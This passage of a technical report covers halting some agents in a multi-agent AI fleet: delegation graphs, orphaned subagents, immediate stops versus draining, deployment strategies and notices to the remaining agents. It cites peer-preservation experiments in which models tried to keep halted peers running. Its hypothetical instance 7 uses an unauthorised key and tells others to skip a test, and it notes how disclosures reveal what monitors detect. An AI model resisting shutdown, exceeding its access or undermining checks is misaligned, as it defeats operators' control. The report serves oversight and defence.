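If errors stay at 6% after the halted agents return and queues are back to normal, the cause may be in the agents' contexts, their stored notes or their weights. The operator can start a new instance with the current weights and no notes, and give it the same tasks. If its error rate is 6%, the weights have probably changed. If its error rate is the earlier 4%, the cause is more likely to be the context or the notes.

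The remaining agents' error rate can also rise simply because the tasks they take over from the stopped agents are harder. Measuring errors on a standard set of test tasks avoids this problem, but agents might remember the tests or mention them to one another. Zheng and colleagues questioned their agents every five rounds without adding the questions to the agents' history or memory. An operator could similarly copy an agent's current state, test the copy in isolation and then delete it.

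### How close existing experiments come

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly halted AI agents in some groups and compared the agents still running with those in groups without halts. Experiments on halts usually don't measure the agents left running. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), an agent runs one or two commands to check a server's health, then receives an order to halt. The researchers count how many more commands it runs, which measures only the agent that was supposed to stop. Lu and colleagues removed agents from teams but measured the whole team's success.

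The closest design to a halting experiment tests an instruction instead. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) simulated groups of ten agents in an increasingly coercive residential facility. In each group, 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the agents were instructed to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. In the mixed groups, these agents were chosen at random. Increasing the share of instructed agents lowered an index of harmful group behavior in English but raised it in Japanese. In a later test, the increase in Japanese depended on the model.

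Fukui's main indices combine instructed and uninstructed agents, so they correspond to Hudgens and Halloran's overall effect. Scoring only the uninstructed agents and comparing their scores across shares of instructed agents would give the spillover effect. The same analysis would work for a partial halt if the operator paused the chosen agents instead of instructing them.

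## Choosing which agents to stop, in what order, and what to tell the rest

The effect of a partial halt on the remaining agents depends partly on how the operator carries it out. Before stopping an agent, the operator has to find out what depends on it, choose whether to stop it immediately or gradually, and decide what to tell the others. A procedure that works well for a software update can be harmful when the operator suspects misconduct.

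### Mapping what the halt will affect

The operator needs to know who delegates work to whom, what each agent can write to, and which credentials it shares. Written plans may be out of date, so a practitioner interviewed by IT Brew recommends checking an agent's last 60 days of activity against what its owners assume it does. Another recommends a separate key for each agent. If ten coding agents share a key, revoking it cuts off all ten.

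Shared files can also spread the effects of a halt. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, a developer's account of working with subagents, describes an agent that ran "git stash" while other agents were writing in the same folder. The command sets aside uncommitted changes to existing files, whoever made them. Nothing broke that time, but an operator who undoes a stopped agent's changes in a shared folder could easily remove other agents' work too.

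Delegation is harder to map when several agents use the same subagent. Suppose instance 3 has launched subagent 3a to write tests and subagent 3b to move user accounts, and instance 5 also sends work to 3b. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent such delegations as arrows in a graph G. If the operator withdraws one delegation, e, the agents that should lose their authority are

reach(G) \ reach(G without e).

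Here reach(G) is the set of agents that have a path of valid delegations from the operator, and the backslash means "except those in". When the operator withdraws instance 3's authority, instance 3 and 3a lose their paths, but 3b still has one through instance 5. Stopping all of instance 3's descendants would therefore also stop 3b, a subagent that instance 5 needs.

Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a common agent framework. In 320 cases, stopping all descendants would have cut off a shared agent that still had another valid delegation. The researchers chose the workflows themselves, so this doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. A halt can also stop too few agents if it is limited to one organization's systems, because it misses subagents running on another's.

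An operator halting several agents needs to work out the effects of all the halts together. If the operator checks instances 3 and 5 separately, each check leaves 3b running because the other instance still delegates to it. But once both stop, 3b has no valid delegation left.

This calculation identifies which agents still have permission to work, but not which ones the stopped agent has influenced. Subagent 3b could keep moving accounts in the way instance 3 told it to. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose letting a shared worker continue only with work that someone has explicitly transferred to a remaining source of authority. The operator has four main choices of scope:

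| What the operator stops | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | least disruption | its subagents and the agents it influenced carry on |
| The agent and its descendants | ends the work it delegated | may stop subagents that others need |
| Every agent connected to it by messages or shared files | includes those it may have influenced | may include most of the fleet |
| The whole fleet | doesn't require an accurate map | stops all healthy work, while scheduled jobs may still run |

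In the ten-agent fleet, one notes file connects all the agents, so the third choice is the same as the fourth. An operator who wants to be able to halt smaller groups has to separate the groups' files beforehand.

The operator can also restrict an agent without stopping it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, recommends narrowing an agent's powers when terminating it would cause significant loss. For example, a coding agent could keep permission to read the repository but lose permission to change it. This is useful when the operator knows which power is the problem, but risky otherwise.

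### Subagents that outlive their coordinator

An orphaned subagent is one that keeps running after the agent that launched it has stopped. This can happen because the two are separate processes, so ending one doesn't automatically end the other. A bug report about Claude Code, reposted in SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)*, describes subagents that kept running after the main session crashed, timed out, or even ended normally. They accumulated and used up memory.

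The suggested fix was a command that kills every process whose command line contains "claude" followed by "--resume". That would also kill healthy sessions that someone had resumed, so a careless cleanup of orphaned processes can stop many more sessions than intended.

Status displays don't reliably show which subagents are running. In *Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state*, a support reply on the forum of the coding tool Cursor explains that a subagent labeled "Stopped" is usually still running, and that interrupting it to wake it up can create a duplicate. A user reports in *Subagents and nested subagents disappear from chat pane but still running* that long-running subagents vanished from view while still running. A stopped subagent can also appear to be running. OpenClaw, a program for running agents, doesn't treat a missing end time as permanent proof that a subagent is alive.

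Some agents are designed to keep running after the user closes the window they were started from. Anthropic explains that sessions started from Claude Code's agent view work this way. An operator should therefore check the processes themselves, including those on other machines, to confirm that the agents have stopped.

Orphans can keep working toward a goal the operator meant to end, as the remaining agents did in July 2026 after the attack's main coordinators had stopped. After a routine halt, they may finish useful work but have no agent to send it to. If OpenClaw can't deliver a subagent's result to the agent that requested it, it keeps the result but stops trying to deliver it after seven days. The operator can assign useful orphans to another coordinator and stop the rest.

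Halting a subagent can also delay its lead agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that waits for every subagent in a group to finish before it continues, so a single slow one can block the system. If an operator stopped a subagent without telling the lead agent, the lead agent might wait until a time limit expired.

### Stopping at once or letting the work finish

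Draining means giving an agent no new work and letting it finish its current work before it stops. This avoids half-finished changes but can take a long time. Streak's *Implementing blue/green deployments using Kubernetes and Envoy* describes replacing the 150 copies of a service ten at a time. Each copy had up to 700 seconds to finish its work, so an update could take 15 × 700 seconds, or almost three hours. Streak never hit this worst case, but agent tasks can last much longer than web requests.

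Automatic rules can also prevent draining from finishing. According to skills.sh, Claude Code can run a check when a member of an agent team is about to go idle, and the check can send that agent back to work. An operator who wants to drain the team would have to switch off the check first.

For maintenance, draining is usually worth the wait. For suspected harm, the wait itself is the danger. Suppose W is the value of the work lost by immediately stopping a healthy agent, H is the damage a harmful agent would do while draining, and p is the probability that the agent is harmful. Stopping it at once has the lower expected cost if

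pH > (1 − p)W, or p > W/(H + W).

If stopping an agent immediately would waste one hour of work, and draining a harmful agent would do as much damage as losing 99 hours of work, the operator should stop the agent immediately when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 1%. A pause that saves the agent's context wastes even less work, so even a weak suspicion can justify one. Draining also warns the agent that it is about to stop, which gives it time to leave instructions or background programs behind.

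However, an agent's actions may still take effect after an immediate stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks and found that in all of them, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as canceled. In the five written in Python, this happened when the tool ran in a separate thread, which the cancellation didn't interrupt.

Pausing can leave a similar gap, because it may not stop other actions in the current step. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as a request for human approval ran while the workflow was waiting for the answer, but none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did. When Khan tested real language models on tasks chosen to trigger the problem, an action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The problem is probably rarer in ordinary use, because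 models mostly made important changes one at a time on a benchmark that Khan hadn't designed.

Both problems call for enforcement outside the agent's own software. Khan built a gate that every action has to pass through, and in the same 1,200 runs, no action got through during the pause. The gate works only if the agent cannot bypass it.

Zhu and Wang place a similar barrier at each service that receives an agent's actions. In a simplified example, instance 3's authority has the number 4. A halt raises the number to 5, and the repository then refuses any change marked 4. In a few small tests, canceling the task or raising the number wasn't enough to stop a change that was already scheduled, but adding the barrier at the receiving service stopped it. If a service can't confirm that it has installed the barrier, the system reports the result as indeterminate, no matter how long it has waited.

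*Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) recommends stop controls that "fail closed", so that agents stop if they can't confirm they are allowed to run. This is sensible for dangerous actions, but if ten agents check the same switch, an outage halts all ten.

### Canary, rolling and rainbow releases

Operators usually avoid updating every copy in a fleet at once. In a canary release, they update one copy or a small group first and watch it for problems. The video company Bitmovin described releases with several canary stages (Kubernetes, 2017).

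A canary must run enough tasks to reveal a fault. If a new version of a coding agent fails on 5% of tasks, the chance of at least one failure in 20 tasks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. After 60 tasks, it is 95%. The operator should also watch the other nine agents, since a canary that writes bad notes can harm their work even if it completes its own tasks correctly.

A rolling release updates the fleet in small groups. AWS's *Use rolling deployments* describes a system that lets operators choose the size of each group and how long to monitor the new copies before removing old ones. A blue/green release instead starts a complete new fleet beside the old one. In AWS's *Blue/Green Deployments*, the old fleet stays available until the new one has run well for a set period. This makes it easier to switch back, but the operator temporarily needs about twice as many machines.

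Neither method is ideal if tasks last for hours or days. The chat company Olark had this problem because its servers kept a connection open to every user. An ordinary update restarted all the servers and forced everyone to reconnect (CNCF, 2018). Olark's solution, the rainbow deployment, extends blue/green to more than two versions. New users go to the newest version, while each old version stays up until its existing users have left.

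In 2025, Anthropic adopted rainbow deployments for its research agents, which shift traffic gradually from the old version to the new one while keeping both running. The agents run almost continuously, so an update can arrive at any point in their work, and even a small change can break a task in progress.

If tasks take up to three days and the operator releases a new version every day, four versions may be running at once. This is fairly safe for research agents if each user's question has its own team, because the whole team can finish on the version it started with. The ten coding agents share one repository and one notes file, so a rainbow deployment would mix versions within a single team. Their operator could avoid this by waiting for the current project to end and starting the next one with every agent on the new version.

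LiveKit, which sells hosting for AI agents, recommends checking before a release that the old and new versions can use the same shared state and tools. During the release, the operator should confirm that all new sessions go to the new version and that active sessions on old copies fall to zero.

A rainbow deployment is a poor response to suspected misconduct, because it deliberately lets the old version finish what it is doing.

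### Restarting without repeating or losing work

An agent stopped partway through a long task can continue from a checkpoint, a saved record of its progress. Anthropic's research agents save checkpoints regularly because starting again is expensive and frustrates users. But Restate, which sells software for long-running agents, warns that a history saved by one version of an agent may not work with the next. An operator can avoid this by resuming old tasks on the old version, if that version is still safe to use.

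Resuming can also repeat an action. LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from the beginning, so an agent that sends an email and then asks for approval in the same step will send the email again when it resumes. Khan confirmed this in both the Python and JavaScript versions. Three other frameworks kept completed work instead of repeating it. Six of the 13 relevant incidents Khan found in public bug trackers involved problems of this kind.

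Software designed for long-running work solves only part of this. Temporal, one such system, records the result of each completed action, and in Khan's test it didn't repeat an action after a restart. But a canceled action could still finish if it didn't regularly check in with Temporal. Giving each action a unique number also helps, because the receiving service can recognize and ignore a repeat.

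The operator should also release the stopped agent's claims on tasks, such as the claim files in Carlini's compiler project, but only after making sure that the agent can no longer write to the repository. If the agent is still running when the operator releases its claims, two agents may change the same code.

Claims that expire automatically are convenient after a crash, but they can also restart work that an operator meant to stop. If instance 3's claim on the login rewrite expires after 30 minutes, the task returns to the queue and another instance takes it. An operator who wants the rewrite to end has to cancel the task before the claim expires. If the agent will not be brought back, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends transferring or shutting down the resources it owns as part of removing its identity.

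### What to tell the remaining agents

The other agents can adapt to a halt more easily if they know about it. They can take over open tasks, stop waiting for replies and leave canceled work alone. If they are still learning, a signal that an agent was interrupted also lets them remove the affected steps from their training data. Anthropic gives its agents broad access to written information because, for an agent, "if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist".

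Agents that lose track of one another can waste a lot of work. Claude World, an unofficial site about Claude, describes a team of five agents that received the same work three times because the lead forgot who was doing what. This is one user's observation, but a lead that doesn't know an agent has stopped could make similar mistakes.

The argument against telling the remaining agents is that they may react to the halt. They might hurry to finish before they are stopped too, save copies of their notes elsewhere, or try to keep the agent being halted running, as models did in the peer-preservation experiments. A detailed explanation could make this worse. If the operator announces that a monitor caught instance 7 using a forbidden key, an agent with the same fault learns what the monitor can detect.

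Saying nothing doesn't reliably keep a halt secret. The agents in July 2026 noticed when others stopped posting, and some of their guesses about the cause were wrong. Without an explanation, an agent may also assume a halted teammate has crashed and restart it.

A false explanation can lead other agents to restart one that was halted on purpose. If the operator says that instance 7 crashed, another agent may reasonably try to help by restarting it. False explanations also make true ones less useful. Suppose an operator announces 20 halts as maintenance, but five were investigations. Agents that learn this from old notes or later training have reason to expect a 25% chance that any maintenance notice is covering for an investigation. Those that would react badly to an investigation then have a reason to react badly to routine updates. People who read the same messages may also be misled.

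No published experiment appears to have compared fleets that were told about a halt with fleets that weren't, so the evidence is indirect. Anthropic found that telling an agent when a tool is failing and letting it adapt worked surprisingly well, but it gave no figures, and a broken tool is different from a halted teammate. In Conrad and colleagues' drone simulation, a signal marking overridden steps reduced later collisions, but the signal was given to a single agent about its own interruptions. The peer-preservation experiments suggest that it can be risky for agents to know about a planned shutdown, but none of them included agents that learned of it only afterwards.

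An experiment could compare three honest approaches: no announcement, a short notice with instructions, and a full explanation. Until someone runs it, the short notice seems the best default. It gives the other agents what they need for their work without describing how the operator detected the problem, and the operator can say openly that it is withholding some details. The operator can announce maintenance in advance so that agents can prepare, but if it suspects misconduct, it should send the notice only after the halt has taken effect.

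### The ten-agent fleet during an update

Suppose the machine that runs instances 3 and 7 needs a software update at 14:00. Subagent 3a and a nightly job also run on that machine. Subagent 3b runs elsewhere and can keep working for instance 5.

1. At 13:00, the operator posts a notice that instances 3 and 7 will be away for an hour. It explains that instance 3 will keep the login rewrite and that the others may take any unclaimed task.
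2. The operator stops giving the two instances new work. Instance 7 finishes its task in 20 minutes. Instance 3 needs another five hours, so it saves its changes on a separate branch, tells 3a to stop, and writes a checkpoint.
3. At 14:00, the operator confirms that no agent processes are left on the machine, updates it, and checks that the nightly job is still scheduled.
4. Instance 7 restarts first, as the canary. If its first few tasks go well, instance 3 resumes from its checkpoint and reads what the others have changed since it stopped.

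### The same fleet after suspected misconduct

Now suppose that at 14:10, a log shows instance 7 reading the customer database with a key its task doesn't require. Its note telling the others to skip a test is also still in the shared file.

1. The operator disables instance 7's key and makes the repository and database refuse its requests. If all ten instances use the same key, this interrupts the whole fleet until the other nine have new ones.
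2. The operator stops instance 7 and all its subagents. This includes any that other agents also use, because instance 7 may have given them harmful instructions. They can return after someone has checked their work.
3. Before deleting or restoring anything, the operator copies instance 7's context, messages, notes and logs. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends quarantining suspect material and recording where it spread before deleting it, since a cleanup can destroy the evidence needed to reconstruct what happened.
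4. The operator puts instance 7's tasks on hold and removes its note from the shared file. Instances 1 and 5 have already read the note, so they temporarily lose permission to release code.
5. The operator tells the others that instance 7 has been stopped on purpose, that they must not restart it or take over its tasks, and that they should run the test it told them to skip. The notice adds that the reason is under review.
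6. To find out whether the problem is limited to instance 7, the operator gives a copy of instance 2 the same task in an isolated environment with invented customer data. If the copy also reads the database, the cause may be the shared model or instructions, and the operator should halt the whole fleet. If it doesn't, that is only weak reassurance, because instance 7 may have been responding to something in its own context.

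If the operator had followed the update procedure here, instance 7 would have been warned of the halt and kept its database access for the 20 minutes it needed to finish its task. The other agents could have taken its remaining tasks, and it would have returned with the same context that may have caused the problem. Using the misconduct procedure for the update would have been safer but wasteful, since it would have frozen useful tasks and restricted two healthy agents.

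Sometimes the operator doesn't know which situation applies. An unusual database request could indicate a theft, a badly written task or a bug in the logging software. Blocking the agent's access and pausing it with its context saved is a good first step, because the operator can still resume the work if the suspicion is wrong.
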